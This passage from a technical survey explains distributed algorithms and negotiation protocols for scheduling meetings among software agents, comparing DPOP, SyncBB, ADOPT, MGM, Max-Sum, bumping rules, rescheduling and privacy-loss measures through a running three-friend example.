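SyncBB (synchronous branch and bound), by Hirayama and Yokoo, uses many small messages instead of DPOP's large ones. Its agents follow a fixed order and pass along a partial assignment, which each agent extends with a value for its own variable. *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai, 2019) describes the version that adds up costs. The agents keep an upper bound, which is the cost of the best complete assignment so far. When a partial assignment costs at least that much, the agent holding it tries its next value. If that agent has no values left, it returns the assignment to the previous agent.

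The agents act in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe. Ana's agent starts with Monday morning at a cost of 0, but Ben's agent can't match it and sends it back. Ana's agent then tries Monday afternoon at a cost of 2. Ben's agent raises the total to 6 and Chloe's raises it to 7, so 7 becomes the upper bound. Next, Ana's agent tries Tuesday morning at a cost of 5. Ben's agent raises the total to 6, which is still below 7, but Chloe's cost of 3 would raise it to 9, so her agent rejects the slot. Ana's agent skips Tuesday afternoon because of the flight, and the search ends with Monday afternoon.

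Ben's agent has seen costs of 0, 2 and 5 and can guess why Tuesday afternoon never came up. It knows Ana's row almost as well as it did under DPOP. The upper bound would have protected her only if her cost for Tuesday morning had been 7 or more, because her agent would then have dropped that slot without showing Ben's agent its cost.

SyncBB always finds an optimal assignment. A message holds at most one value per variable plus the costs, but in the worst case the number of messages grows like dⁿ, where n is the number of variables. This hardly matters for a single meeting, because everyone has to match Ana's proposal and she has only four to make. There are more than a billion combinations for ten interlocking meetings and eight slots, and only one agent works at a time. Gershman, Meisels and Zivan (2014) had the waiting agents compute bounds on the current partial assignment, and this beat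 SyncBB by many orders of magnitude.

*An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2003) presents ADOPT, an algorithm in which all the agents work at once. Each agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on the total cost of choosing each of its possible values. It switches to the value with the smallest lower bound as soon as that value looks better, without waiting for proof that its current value is bad.

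This time, Ana is at the top of the tree. In one possible run, her agent starts with Monday morning and drops it when Ben's agent reports an infinite cost. It then tries Monday afternoon, which has a lower bound of 2. Ben's cost of 4 raises that bound to 6, so her agent switches to Tuesday morning, which has a lower bound of 5. Ben's and Chloe's costs raise Tuesday's bound to 9, so her agent returns to Monday afternoon, where Chloe's cost of 1 raises the bound to 7. The lower and upper bounds are now equal, which proves that no lower-cost slot exists, and the agents stop.

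Agents repeat work when they return to options they abandoned. To limit this, an agent gives those below it a threshold, a cost that earlier search has shown they can't beat. Each of them keeps its current value until its own lower bound exceeds that threshold. Users can also accept any answer within a chosen distance of the best. With an allowance of 2 points, the three agents could stop at Tuesday morning. Modi and colleagues tested this on graph coloring, a standard puzzle about giving neighboring points different colors. When allowed up to 5 extra violations, 18 agents finished in under 200 cycles, about a thirty-fifth of the number needed for the exact answer.

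On sparse coloring puzzles with 14 agents, ADOPT was also about 100 times faster than SyncBB, but its worst case is no better. Scheduling meetings was harder than coloring. Maheswaran and colleagues expected ADOPT to schedule their simulated office meetings within a hundred cycles, but it took tens of thousands. At one second per cycle, 20,000 cycles would take more than five hours. They made the search 10 to 100 times faster by making the tree shallower and having each agent send a best-case bound up the tree before the search began. Without the advance bounds, no test with private copies finished within 72,000 cycles. The largest problem they solved had 12 meetings.

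### Improving a schedule one agent at a time

In local methods, the agents start with any assignment and improve it step by step, without a guarantee that the result is optimal. In the maximum gain message algorithm (MGM), each agent sends its current value to its neighbors, works out how much it could lower the cost by changing that value alone, and sends them this gain. An agent then changes its value only if its gain is the largest in its neighborhood.

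The method can get stuck on the kind of problem that private copies create. Suppose the penalty is 100 for each pair of copies that disagree and 1,000 for each veto. Ana's copy starts at Monday afternoon, and Ben's and Chloe's start at Tuesday morning. If Ana's agent moves to Tuesday morning, it removes two disagreements and adds 3 points of inconvenience, for a gain of 197. Ben's agent has nothing to gain by moving, and Chloe's could gain only 2. Ana's agent moves, so all three copies are at Tuesday morning, with a total inconvenience of 9. The total would be 7 on Monday afternoon, but any agent that moves there alone creates two disagreements, so none moves again.

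In the distributed stochastic algorithm (DSA), agents do not exchange gains, and each decides partly at random whether to move. Randomness helps when two agents would otherwise keep swapping slots. It can also get agents out of some dead ends, but it is unlikely to make three copies move to Monday afternoon at the same time.

In both methods, agents send messages only to their neighbors in each round, and each message contains a single slot or a single gain. In *DCOP Games for Multi-agent Coordination*, Pearce, Maheswaran and Tambe (2004) proved for a class of local algorithms that the solution never gets worse from one step to the next. MGM has this property, so its agents can stop at any time and keep their current solution. Neither method guarantees the quality of the solution, but Fioretto and colleagues recommend both as benchmarks because they tend to find fairly good solutions in practice.

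Region-optimal algorithms let groups of agents change their values together, and they do guarantee an error bound, which depends on the size of the groups. A group of three would find Monday afternoon at once. But one agent usually solves the whole group's problem, so one of Ana, Ben and Chloe's agents would become the central planner.

### Max-Sum

Max-Sum also works in rounds, but its agents exchange rows of costs. It treats each variable and each cost function as a node in a graph and links each function to the variables it covers. A variable sends each of its functions the sum of the rows it has received from its other functions. A function sends each of its variables a row that gives, for each value of that variable, the lowest total of the function's own cost and the costs in the rows from its other variables. Each variable then adds up all the rows it has received and picks the value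 with the lowest total.

On the chain from Ana to Ben to Chloe, this gives the same result as DPOP. Ana's agent receives (∞, 5, 4, 2), the sum of Ben's and Chloe's rows, and adds her own to get (∞, 7, 9, ∞). The other two agents get the same totals, so all three know how much the totals for the two open slots differ. Under DPOP, only Chloe's agent knew this. However, rows now travel in both directions, so Ben's agent reads Chloe's row as well as Ana's.

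Loops can make an agent count some people's costs more often than others'. If all three copies are linked directly to each other, Ben's row reaches Ana both directly and through Chloe, and in the second round Ana's agent counts Ben's and Chloe's costs twice but Ana's only once. Suppose Chloe's cost for Monday afternoon were 2. The true totals would be 8 for Monday afternoon and 9 for Tuesday morning, but Ana's agent would compute 14 and 13 and choose the wrong slot. In this small loop, the agent counts everyone's costs equally often two rounds later. In larger graphs with many loops, the messages may never stop changing.

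Max-Sum is optimal on graphs without loops but has no quality guarantee on other graphs. Bounded Max-Sum removes links until no loops remain, solves the remaining problem and computes a bound on the error. Each Max-Sum message has only d entries, but the work of computing it can grow exponentially with the number of variables a function covers. Some versions handle continuous values, which would suit prices better than a finite list. *New Algorithms for Functional Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2019) points out that these versions also have no quality guarantee on general graphs.

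The table below follows Fioretto and colleagues' comparison, which assumes that each agent controls one variable. Here l is the largest number of neighbors any agent has, and r is the number of rounds. The entries show growth rates, not exact counts.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Number of messages | Largest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | Optimal | n | dʷ |
| SyncBB | Optimal | dⁿ | n |
| ADOPT | Optimal, or within a chosen error | dⁿ | n |
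| MGM and DSA | None | r × n × l | 1 |
| Max-Sum | Optimal without loops, otherwise none | r × n × l | d |

For agents that represent a few people with a few meetings, DPOP is probably the best default. The messages stay small, nobody waits long, and the result is exact. Its main drawback at that scale is the information it reveals to Ben's agent.

### Assumptions that real principals break

These guarantees hold for the table the agents enter. Fioretto and colleagues describe the classical DCOP as fully cooperative, with complete knowledge and an unchanging environment, but people with separate interests violate all three conditions.

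If Ben exaggerates his cost for Monday afternoon, DPOP moves the meeting to Tuesday morning, just as the trusted planner would. DPOP also makes lying easier, because Ben's agent sees Ana's costs before it reports his. The agent could also report Ben's costs honestly but change Ana's. If it passed on an infinite cost for Monday afternoon, Chloe's agent would see only the sum and couldn't tell who had vetoed that time. A later variant, M-DPOP, uses payments to remove the incentive for such lies.

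The agents also don't know their principals' costs exactly. Monday afternoon beats Tuesday morning by 2 points, and that difference depends on six entries. If each entry may be wrong by 1 point, the difference may be wrong by up to 6. A proof of optimality then isn't worth thousands of extra cycles, and ADOPT's option of stopping within a few points of the best is more sensible. Errors about vetoes are more serious, because nothing the other agents report can outweigh an infinite cost.

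Calendars also change while the agents are exchanging messages. If Ana's flight moves after her agent has sent its row, Ben's and Chloe's agents finish the calculation with the old numbers. Petcu's doctoral thesis (2007) addresses problems that change.

Privacy doesn't fit into the objective either. *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of students in Paris, Berlin and Brussels who want to meet in London, Madrid or Rome. Their travel costs total $230 for London, $910 for Madrid and $690 for Rome, so London is the cheapest choice. But a student's travel costs can reveal where that student lives. The students pay for travel only to the city they finally choose, whereas they lose privacy with every city they propose. Two algorithms can therefore both choose London yet cause very different losses of privacy. A DCOP's cost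 functions can't represent this difference because they depend only on the final assignment.

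## Agreeing on a meeting and revising it when calendars change

DPOP and similar algorithms need every agent to run the same algorithm on the same encoding of the problem. People arrange meetings with much less setup. Someone suggests a time, the others say yes or no, and they repeat this until they find a time everyone can make. A scheduling protocol sets rules for this process, such as who may propose times, how many options a message contains, and when a yes becomes binding.

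### Proposals and replies

*Adaptive surrogate agents* (Sen and Durfee, 1994) set out a pattern that most later work follows. One agent, the host, is responsible for the meeting. It searches its principal's calendar and offers one or more times to the other agents, the invitees. They reply, and the host either confirms a time that suits everyone or makes a new offer. Ordinary calendar invitations work in nearly the same way. CalConnect, a calendar standards consortium, points out that only the organizer sees the replies, and that a second proposed time may not suit people who could have made the first.

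In the simplest version, the host offers one slot at a time, starting with the one least inconvenient for its own principal, and the invitees answer only yes or no. The three friends' agents did this in the opening example. They settled on Tuesday morning (a total inconvenience of 9) when Ben's agent hosted and on Monday afternoon (7) when Ana's did. Each run took ten messages, with four in each of two rounds and two to confirm. Ana and Ben each do 3 points better when their own agent hosts.

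Offering several slots at once saves a round of messages. Ben's agent can send all three slots that he can make, and the other two agents accept Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning, so six messages are enough. The meeting still goes to Tuesday morning, because Ben's agent chooses among the accepted slots without knowing how inconvenient each one is for the others. Counter-offers can change the result. Suppose Ben's agent proposes Tuesday afternoon, and Ana's and Chloe's agents each reply with the two Monday slots, which are the most convenient for their principals. Ben can make only Monday afternoon, so a host agent that takes the first workable slot confirms it. A host agent that considers only Ben's convenience would propose Tuesday morning instead.

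Sen and Durfee calculated how many rounds a host needs on average to schedule a meeting. In one of their cases, three people want a two-hour meeting, and the host has three possible times in each of ten five-hour blocks. Offering one time per round takes 6.7 rounds, and offering three takes 2.6. In another case, the host's free time varies from block to block and one invitee's calendar is fullest in the early blocks, which raises the averages to 10.7 and 3.8. The agents in that case can cut the average to 2.2 rounds by first exchanging how many openings they have in each block and starting where all of them are freest, but this reveals roughly how busy each person is and when.

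The pattern has changed little. In Chronary's scheduling service for agents, an organizer's agent can offer 1 to 20 slots to up to 50 participants, who can accept, decline or counter-propose (*Multi-agent scheduling and negotiation*).

### When a yes becomes a promise

After Ana's agent accepts Tuesday morning, someone else may request the same slot before Ben's agent confirms. Ana's agent can hold the slot and refuse other requests until Ben's agent replies, or leave it open and risk having to withdraw its acceptance. Holding the slot lets Ana's agent keep its commitment but may block another meeting that would have happened.

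Sen and Durfee's rule of thumb is that an agent should hold a slot for a proposed meeting when the proposal will probably succeed, unless many other meetings are competing for that part of the calendar and this one could happen at many other times. If the proposal will probably fail, the agent should leave the slot open unless the meeting has few possible times left and little else is competing for them.

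Crawford and Veloso (2004), in *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, made the strength of the promise part of the message. Their agents attach one of four labels to a slot:

- POSSIBLE offers the slot without promising it.
- PENDING, from the host, asks the others to commit. An invitee accepts by replying PENDING.
- CONFIRMED puts the meeting in the calendar, once every invitee has replied PENDING.
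- IMPOSSIBLE withdraws a request or cancels a confirmed meeting.

An agent may mark a slot PENDING for only one meeting at a time. This keeps it from promising the slot twice, but it can also make two meetings block each other. If two meetings both need Ana and Ben, and Ana's agent has promised Tuesday morning to one host while Ben's has promised it to the other, each host gets a refusal even though either meeting could have used the slot. Even after a meeting is confirmed, the host can cancel it, and an invitee can ask the host to do so.

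*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests language-model assistants without using a confirmation message. Two assistants each place a hold on one of eight slots and can see both holds on every turn. The test books the meeting as soon as the holds match. This is simple, but it relies on a referee that can see both holds, and two companies' assistants may not have one.

Some answers don't fit any of these labels. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, describe an attendee who has conflicts in both proposed slots. He asks the others to settle on one before he tries to move his existing appointment, so his acceptance depends on people outside the conversation. Other attendees may come only if someone else does, or may be willing to send a substitute.

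Renting and colleagues argue for negotiation over central planning partly because people already arrange meetings this way. Negotiation also doesn't require a trusted authority, and in principle each side reveals only what the next step needs. They prefer fixed protocols to open conversation between agents because they think open conversation makes the problem harder. Their position paper reports no experiments. The conditional yes is also a modest reason to doubt their preference, since it is easy to express in a sentence but awkward in a protocol that wasn't designed for it.

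### Two complete protocols

Zou and colleagues built conventional protocols into CalBench for comparison with language-model agents. Two of them differ sharply in what the participants reveal. The protocol in which everyone sends full costs is IMAP, named after the incremental multiagent agreement problem:

1. The participant with the lowest identification number initiates the meeting and asks each of the others for the cost of every slot.
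2. Each replies with 0 for a free slot, or with the cost of moving an errand if the errand can go to a free slot. It marks every other slot as infeasible.
3. The initiator adds its own costs, picks the feasible slot with the lowest total, taking the earlier slot if there is a tie, and announces it.
4. Everyone enters that slot.

For the three friends, this takes six messages and settles on Monday afternoon, no matter who initiates. But IMAP never moves a meeting that people have already agreed on. In CalBench, the penalty for moving a two-person meeting is 2 points in all, while the penalty for moving the most troublesome errands is 3, so IMAP sometimes moves an errand when moving a meeting would carry a smaller penalty.

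SD-MAP, where SD stands for scheduling difficulty, replaces the costs with yes-or-no answers:

1. The initiator goes through its possible slots in calendar order and proposes one at a time.
2. Each of the others replies PENDING if the slot is free, holds a movable errand, or holds a meeting that the bumping rule below allows the new one to displace. Otherwise it replies IMPOSSIBLE.
3. If everyone replies PENDING, the initiator confirms the slot. If not, it tries the next one, and the meeting fails when none is left.
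4. Anyone who has displaced an earlier meeting asks that meeting's initiator to find it a new slot. The initiator proposes one to the affected participants. If nothing works, the displaced meeting goes back to its old slot.

The friends again get Monday afternoon, but only because it comes before Tuesday morning. If the order of the four slots were reversed, SD-MAP would stop at Tuesday morning and the total would be 9. Costs of 1 and 5 both produce the reply PENDING.

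The bumping rule compares how hard it would be to reschedule the two meetings. Each participant a has a difficulty weight σ(a), and the difficulty Δ of a meeting M, as seen by one participant, is the sum over the others:

Δ(M) = Σ σ(a), over the other participants a in M.

A new meeting may displace an old one only if the old one has a strictly lower Δ. In CalBench every weight is 1, so a new meeting can displace only a smaller one.

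### Which meeting should give way

Modi and Veloso (2005) showed in *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem* that the number of attendees is a crude measure of how hard a meeting is to schedule. They simulated an organization of 32 people in four ranks, with 50-slot calendars that were 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% full. In every run, the agents had to schedule one new four-person meeting and find new times for any meetings they bumped. A run failed if any meeting was left without a slot.

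The researchers compared four rules. An agent could always accept a proposal and bump whatever was in the way, never bump anything, or bump only meetings with fewer participants. The fourth rule used how full people's calendars were. If two participants' calendars are 90% and 40% full, the chance that a given slot is free for both is about 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The agent bumps the old meeting only if its participants have a better chance of finding a common slot than those of the new one. (The paper's printed formula calls this chance the "difficulty," which reverses the rule, but the text makes the intention clear.)

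| Rule | Failed runs, of 500 | Average rounds | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bump | 77% | 300 | 2,843 |
| Never bump | About half | 13 | 80 |
| Bump smaller meetings | 28% | 9.6 | 38 |
| Bump meetings that are easier to reschedule | 2% | 10.4 | 49 |

Agents that refuse to bump existing meetings often fail because common free slots are rare. With one participant from each rank, the chance that a slot is free for all four is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 1%, so a 50-slot week has about 0.5 such slots on average. Agents that always bump keep displacing one another's meetings until time runs out, and more than 350 of the 500 runs had over 16 bumps.

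The last two rules differ in cases such as a meeting between two people whose calendars are both 90% full. Under the head-count rule, a new meeting of four people whose calendars are 30% full would displace it. But the two busy people have only a 1% chance of both being free in a given slot, compared with 24% for all four of the others, so the new meeting should go in a different slot.

Modi and Veloso's result depends on every agent using the same rule and knowing how full the others' calendars are. Sharing how full a calendar is reveals much less than sharing its contents, but people may still prefer not to. Even the best rule failed in about 20% of runs when the new meeting had ten participants. SD-MAP, as Zou and colleagues ran it, uses the head count, so it is the weaker of the two informed rules despite its name.

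Deciding by head count does provably limit disruption. A meeting of n people can bump at most n − 1 others, each with at most n − 1 participants. Each of those can bump at most n − 2 more, and so on down to the smallest meeting size, k. For n = 4 and k = 2, the limit is 3 + 3 × 2, or 9 bumps. For n = 6 and the same k, it is 205. In the four-person runs, the actual number was usually well below 9.

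Crawford and Veloso found that reluctance to move existing meetings can also slow scheduling. Twenty agents with 50-slot calendars had to schedule 20 new meetings, one of which included everyone. The number of messages hardly changed when the agents started with anywhere from 10 to 100 existing meetings. It rose sharply at 120, because the largest meetings then fitted only if others moved. Each agent offered one occupied slot per message, so finding a common slot took many rounds. Once the agents had found one, they moved the smaller meetings quickly.

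### A better slot after the agreement

A schedule may be reopened to fit in a new meeting or because, as *Distributed Meeting Scheduling* notes, people's own circumstances change their constraints. Suppose the friends have settled on Monday afternoon, but the airline then moves Ana's flight and she can meet on Tuesday afternoon at a cost of 3. Tuesday afternoon now has a total cost of 3 + 0 + 2, or 5, compared with 7 for Monday afternoon.

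If moving the meeting adds 1 point of inconvenience per person, for rearranging travel or just remembering a new time, the new time's total rises from 5 to 8. Staying totals 7, so the group should stay. Ben would be 3 points better off after the move, but Ana and Chloe would each be 2 points worse off. If Ana's inconvenience at the new time were 1 point instead of 3, the total including the move would be 6, and the group should switch.

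Computer scientists model such situations as a dynamic DCOP, a sequence of ordinary DCOPs in which each may differ from the one before in its costs, vetoes, variables or participants. With a penalty for switching, the agents at step t look for the assignment σ that minimizes

Fₜ(σ) + Σ sᵢ, over every agent i whose value changes.

Fₜ(σ) is the total cost under the current table, and sᵢ is what a change costs agent i's principal. Each agent can add this penalty to its own row by raising every entry except the current slot, so the algorithms for ordinary DCOPs still work. Here is the friends' table after Ana's flight has moved:

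| Including the cost of moving | Monday morning | Monday afternoon | Tuesday morning | Tuesday afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | veto | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chloe | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | impossible | 7 | 12 | 8 |

Now suppose Ben loses Monday afternoon to something he can't move. Tuesday afternoon is then the best choice, at 8, but the friends can find it only if Ana's agent has mentioned that her flight moved. Otherwise, they would move the meeting to Tuesday morning, at 12. An improvement too small to justify a move can still be worth reporting as a fallback, although reporting it reveals a little more about Ana's week.

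Without a switching penalty, small fluctuations would keep moving the meeting. If Chloe's cost for Monday afternoon alternated between 1 and 4 in the original table, the meeting would move to Tuesday morning and back for gains of 1 or 2 points. Renting and colleagues warn that rescheduling for tiny gains undermines cooperation that benefits everyone. A realistic penalty should probably also grow as the meeting approaches, since a new time is easier to accept a week ahead than the night before. Each agent reports its own principal's penalty, so it can exaggerate that penalty to keep a slot that suits its principal.

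### Reusing the earlier calculation

The simplest response to a change is to solve the whole problem again. This takes little work for a single meeting, but every new run takes time and makes the agents share their private preferences again.

When a calendar changes, the agents can often reuse much of their earlier work. In the DPOP run described earlier, costs went from Ana's agent to Ben's to Chloe's. If Ana's row changes, the agents have to redo all the later sums. If only Chloe's row changes, her agent still has the sum of the other two, (∞, 6, 6, ∞). If her cost for Monday afternoon rises to 4, the total is 10 for that slot and 9 for Tuesday morning. Adding everyone's cost of moving raises Tuesday morning to 12, so her agent keeps Monday afternoon and sends no messages. In a larger tree, only the agents between the change and the root have to recompute their sums, which is a reason to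 put the people with the most changeable calendars near the root.

After a change, search algorithms such as ADOPT can keep their old lower bounds if costs have only risen, but if a cost has fallen, some of those bounds may be too high. An agent that kept its infinite lower bound for Tuesday afternoon after Ana's flight moved would never try that slot again. A fall in cost therefore requires more new search than a rise does, unless the agents know which bounds depended on the old cost and discard only those.

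### Planning for changes in advance

Agents can also take likely changes into account before they agree. Go back to the original table and suppose Ben's agent thinks there is a chance p that he will lose Monday afternoon, while Tuesday morning is certain to remain available. If the group chooses Monday afternoon and has to move, it ends up with a cost of 9 for the new slot plus 3 for the move. The expected cost of choosing Monday afternoon is

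(1 − p) × 7 + p × 12 = 7 + 5p.

Choosing Tuesday morning right away has a cost of 9, so it is the better choice if p is above 40%. If moving the meeting added no cost, the expected cost of starting with the best slot would be 7 + 2p, which is never more than 9, so the group could safely take that slot now and move the meeting later if necessary.

A proactive dynamic DCOP extends this calculation to a series of possible changes. The agents have probabilities for how the costs will change, and they choose the assignments that minimize the expected sum of future costs, including the cost of switching. Later costs often count for less. The calculation grows quickly, because if ten people each have two possible rows, there are 1,024 possible tables at each step and more than a billion sequences over three steps. The probabilities are also hard to get and sometimes sensitive. Ben's agent may know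 that his hospital often changes appointments, but if it says he has a 40% chance of canceling, others may ask why.

Agents can prepare for change without estimating probabilities by leaving room in the calendar. In *Unsupervised Surrogate Agents and Search Bias Change in Flexible Distributed Scheduling*, Sen and Durfee (1995) compared ways of choosing meeting times. Agents that always take the earliest free slot fill up the next few days, so an urgent meeting forces cancellations. Spreading meetings evenly leaves space for urgent ones but breaks the remaining free time into pieces too short for a long meeting.

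The simulations used ten agents with 14-day calendars and ran 1,000 times for each setting. When each host put meetings where its own calendar was emptiest, the agents failed to schedule noticeably more of the requested meeting hours as the calendars filled up. When the agents jointly looked for the emptiest day, they needed fewer rounds than with either of the other methods but exchanged considerably more information.

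Renting and colleagues suggest counting how often a system reschedules meetings, since frequent rescheduling may mean that its agents are bad at foreseeing conflicts. Evaluations should report this count with the share of meetings that the system manages to schedule, because agents can avoid rescheduling and still fail often. Modi and Veloso's agents that never bumped an existing meeting failed in about half their runs.

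### How calendars come to disagree

Moving one meeting can displace others. Suppose Ben's employer calls a six-person meeting for Monday afternoon. SD-MAP ranks meetings by head count, so this one displaces the friends' meeting, which moves to Tuesday morning and displaces Chloe's meeting with a colleague. *Integrating Meeting and Individual Events Scheduling* describes this as a recursive process that can draw in one new group of agents after another. The chain eventually ends, because each meeting must be smaller than the one that displaced it, but the last meeting may not find a slot. If Chloe's colleague has no other time, SD-MAP returns their meeting to Tuesday morning, leaving Chloe double-booked with the friends' meeting. The agents can avoid this by finding a slot for every meeting in the chain before moving any of them.

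Outdated information causes a simpler kind of conflict. At 9:00, Ana's agent tells Ben's agent that Tuesday morning is free. At 9:10, it accepts a dental appointment for that time, and at 9:20 Ben's agent confirms the meeting. Sharing whole calendars doesn't solve the problem. Crawford and Veloso note that even a complete copy may be out of date when it arrives, because its owner's agent may be negotiating other meetings simultaneously.

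With a tentative hold in place, Ana's agent would have declined the dentist appointment, or at least asked her first. But holds also need to end. In Modi and Veloso's protocol, an agent holds every slot it has accepted until the host confirms a time or gives up. After four failed rounds, Ana's agent may be holding four slots for one meeting, and if the host's computer crashes, those slots stay blocked.

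An expiry time limits how long other agents can rely on an answer. Ana's agent might say that Tuesday morning is free and that this answer expires at noon, after which Ben's agent has to ask again. Renting and colleagues allow for a yes that is valid only if the group reaches agreement within a set time. A short expiry suits software that replies in seconds, but a person who has to approve the meeting may need a day. Crawford and Veloso suggest that the host repeat an unanswered request and eventually assume that the other agent is down.

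Calendars can also end up different because an update stops halfway. If the friends decide to move to Tuesday afternoon, Ana's and Chloe's agents may make the change while Ben's fails to, and Ben then turns up alone on Monday. CalBench prevents part of this problem by checking each agent's changes as a batch and making either all of them or none. For example, a batch might move an errand and put a meeting in its place. But each batch covers only one calendar. If Ben's agent uses up its retries without submitting a valid batch, the others' changes still go through, and the calendars no longer match.

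Database engineers solve the same problem across several computers with a procedure called two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinator asks every agent whether it can make the change. Each agent checks its calendar and, if it can, holds the new slot, keeps the old entry and replies that it is ready. In the second phase, the coordinator tells everyone to make the change if all of them were ready, and otherwise to drop it. The old meeting stays in place until a new one is certain. The same procedure can cover a whole chain of bumps if everyone in the chain takes part.

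Two-phase commit works badly with expiry times. Suppose Ben's agent replies that it is ready, hears nothing and lets its hold expire, while the coordinator's instruction to go ahead has already reached Ana's and Chloe's agents. The calendars then disagree again. An agent can therefore safely let an offer expire before it says it is ready, but afterward it has to keep the hold until it learns the decision, asking the other participants if necessary. If none of them knows, it has to wait. A bank can require its computers to do this, but Ben's agent would have to explain to him why it is keeping his Tuesday afternoon free for a meeting that may never take place, and he can always overrule it.

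## What the agents' messages give away

While the agents negotiate, hold slots and move meetings, each one also learns about people it does not represent. Ana's agent needs to know whether Ben can come on Monday morning, but it has no need to know about the hospital. Several kinds of fact can leak along the way, and a method that hides one may expose another:

- Who takes part. If a recruiter is on the invitation list, anyone who sees the list can guess that Ana is looking for a new job.
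- Who is linked to whom. When a new meeting bumps an old one, the people in the old one may find out whom Ben has to see instead.
- Costs and vetoes, the entries in the friends' table. Under DPOP, Ben's agent read all four of Ana's.
- The final decision. The three friends have to know when they are meeting, but a server that passes their messages along does not.
- The reason behind a constraint, such as Ben's hospital appointment.

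People often care more about hiding why they are free or busy than about hiding the schedule itself. *Distributed Constraint Problems for Utilitarian Agents with Privacy Concerns, Recast as POMDPs* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student who is arranging a meeting with a professor and wants to hide being busy at ten. The student values this secret at $2,000, the pay from a second job. Another student has boasted of a job interview at eight and would rather pay $1,000 than admit to being free then, because that would reveal that there is no interview.

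### Putting a number on the loss

Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, treat privacy as a person's comfort with what others believe about them. VPS is a family of measures with three parts:

- S is the set of states a person might be in. If Ana is either free or busy in each of four slots, she has 2⁴, or 16, possible calendars.
- P is an observer's set of probabilities for those states. Ben's agent might start by treating all 16 calendars as equally likely.
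- V is a function that gives the value Ana places on Ben's agent having those beliefs.

Her privacy loss is V(P before the negotiation) − V(P after it).

A simple version looks at one slot at a time. Ben's agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that Ana is free in slot t and ends with a probability pₜ. Her loss is

L = Σ |pₜ − 0.5|, summed over the slots.

Each slot adds 0.5 to the score once Ben's agent knows for certain whether Ana is free then. Telling it her availability for all four slots therefore scores 2.0. In the run where Ben's agent made the proposals, Ana's agent refused Tuesday afternoon and accepted Tuesday morning, which scores 1.0. But that run produced a schedule with a total cost of 9, 2 more than the best one.

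Protecting Ana's privacy did not require the extra 2 points. When her agent made the proposals, it offered the two Monday slots, so Ben's agent again learned two entries. Her loss was again 1.0, and the group got its best slot.

Maheswaran and colleagues compared six ways of choosing V, all on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the observer knows everything). Three of them score the calendar as a whole. After two answers, 4 of Ana's 16 possible calendars remain, and the three measures disagree widely about what she has lost:

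| What the measure counts | Calculation | Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendars ruled out | 12 of a possible 15 | 0.8 |
| Uncertainty removed, in bits | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Fall in the chance that a random guess at her calendar is wrong | from 15/16 to 3/4, where full knowledge would make it 0 | 0.2 |

The other three measures work slot by slot and all give 0.5 here, as does the simple score when divided by its maximum of 2.0. So an algorithm's designers could report a loss of 20% or 80% from the same two messages. Maheswaran and colleagues find the guessing measure the easiest to dismiss. An observer who starts with 10,000 possible states has to narrow them down to 20 before that measure shows a 5% loss.

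The simple score also gives Ben's hospital appointment the same weight as a morning at the gym. It assumes that observers start out knowing nothing, so if a colleague of Ana's is already 90% sure that she is free on Monday, it records a loss of 0.4 before anyone has sent a message. It also counts lies. If Ana's agent falsely vetoes Tuesday morning and Ben's agent believes it, the score rises by 0.5, although Ben's agent has learned nothing true.

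Scoring each negotiation separately misses patterns across negotiations. One refusal on a Monday morning reveals little, but someone who has arranged meetings with Ben for three months may notice that he is never free on alternate Mondays and suspect that he is having regular medical treatment.

Observers can also combine what they know. In the DPOP run, Chloe's agent received (∞, 6, 6, ∞), the sum of Ana's and Ben's rows. If Ana later shows Chloe her row, (0, 2, 5, ∞), Chloe can subtract it and learn that Ben vetoed Monday morning and that his entries for the next two slots are 4 and 1. Only his entry for Tuesday afternoon remains hidden, because Ana's flight ruled that slot out.

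The general form of VPS can handle most of this. Observers can start with any beliefs and pool what they know, and each person can value secrets differently. Someone may even want others to know a fact, like a vegetarian whose colleagues are ordering lunch. But somebody has to supply these probabilities and values, and few people could say what an observer already suspects about them.

### Whether distributing the computation protects privacy

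*Privatizing Constraint Optimization* (Greenstadt, 2006) recounts how concern about central servers led to distributed algorithms, which people thought were more private because they spread the information among many agents.

Maheswaran and colleagues tested that belief in a 2005 paper. Three agents had to schedule one meeting for all three of their principals and another for two of them. Each agent kept secret how much its principal valued keeping each slot free. All the agents knew who was in which meeting and what each meeting was worth to each participant. The researchers varied the number of slots and the number of possible values from three to seven.

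For comparison, suppose two of the three agents send everything to the third, which solves the problem alone. There are six ways for one of three people to learn about another. The third agent learns everything in two of them and nobody learns anything in the other four, so the average loss is 2/6, or a third. With N people it is 1/N. SyncBB, the search that passes partial schedules along a chain, lost between 0.45 and 0.9 on every measure except the guessing one. OptAPO, whose agents begin by showing their constraints to their neighbors, lost at least two thirds. By these figures, both distributed methods protected privacy less well than sending everything to one participant.

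The friends' meeting gives a similar result for DPOP. The scores here leave out what everyone learns from the final time. If Ana's and Ben's agents send their full rows to Chloe's agent, it learns eight entries, for a simple score of 4.0. Under DPOP, Ben's agent reads Ana's whole row, which scores 2.0. Chloe's agent sees only sums, but a finite sum means that both Ana and Ben can come, and the two slots with finite sums score another 2.0. An infinite sum means that at least one of them can't come, which lowers each one's chance of being free from 1/2 to 1/3. The two slots with infinite sums add about 0.7, so the total for DPOP is about 4.7.

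These averages give every observer equal weight. Ana may not mind what Chloe knows about her but object strongly to Ben knowing the same things. Maheswaran and colleagues point out that a badly chosen central agent could reverse the ranking. The averages also hide how concentrated the information is, since one agent in the central method ends up with everybody's calendar.

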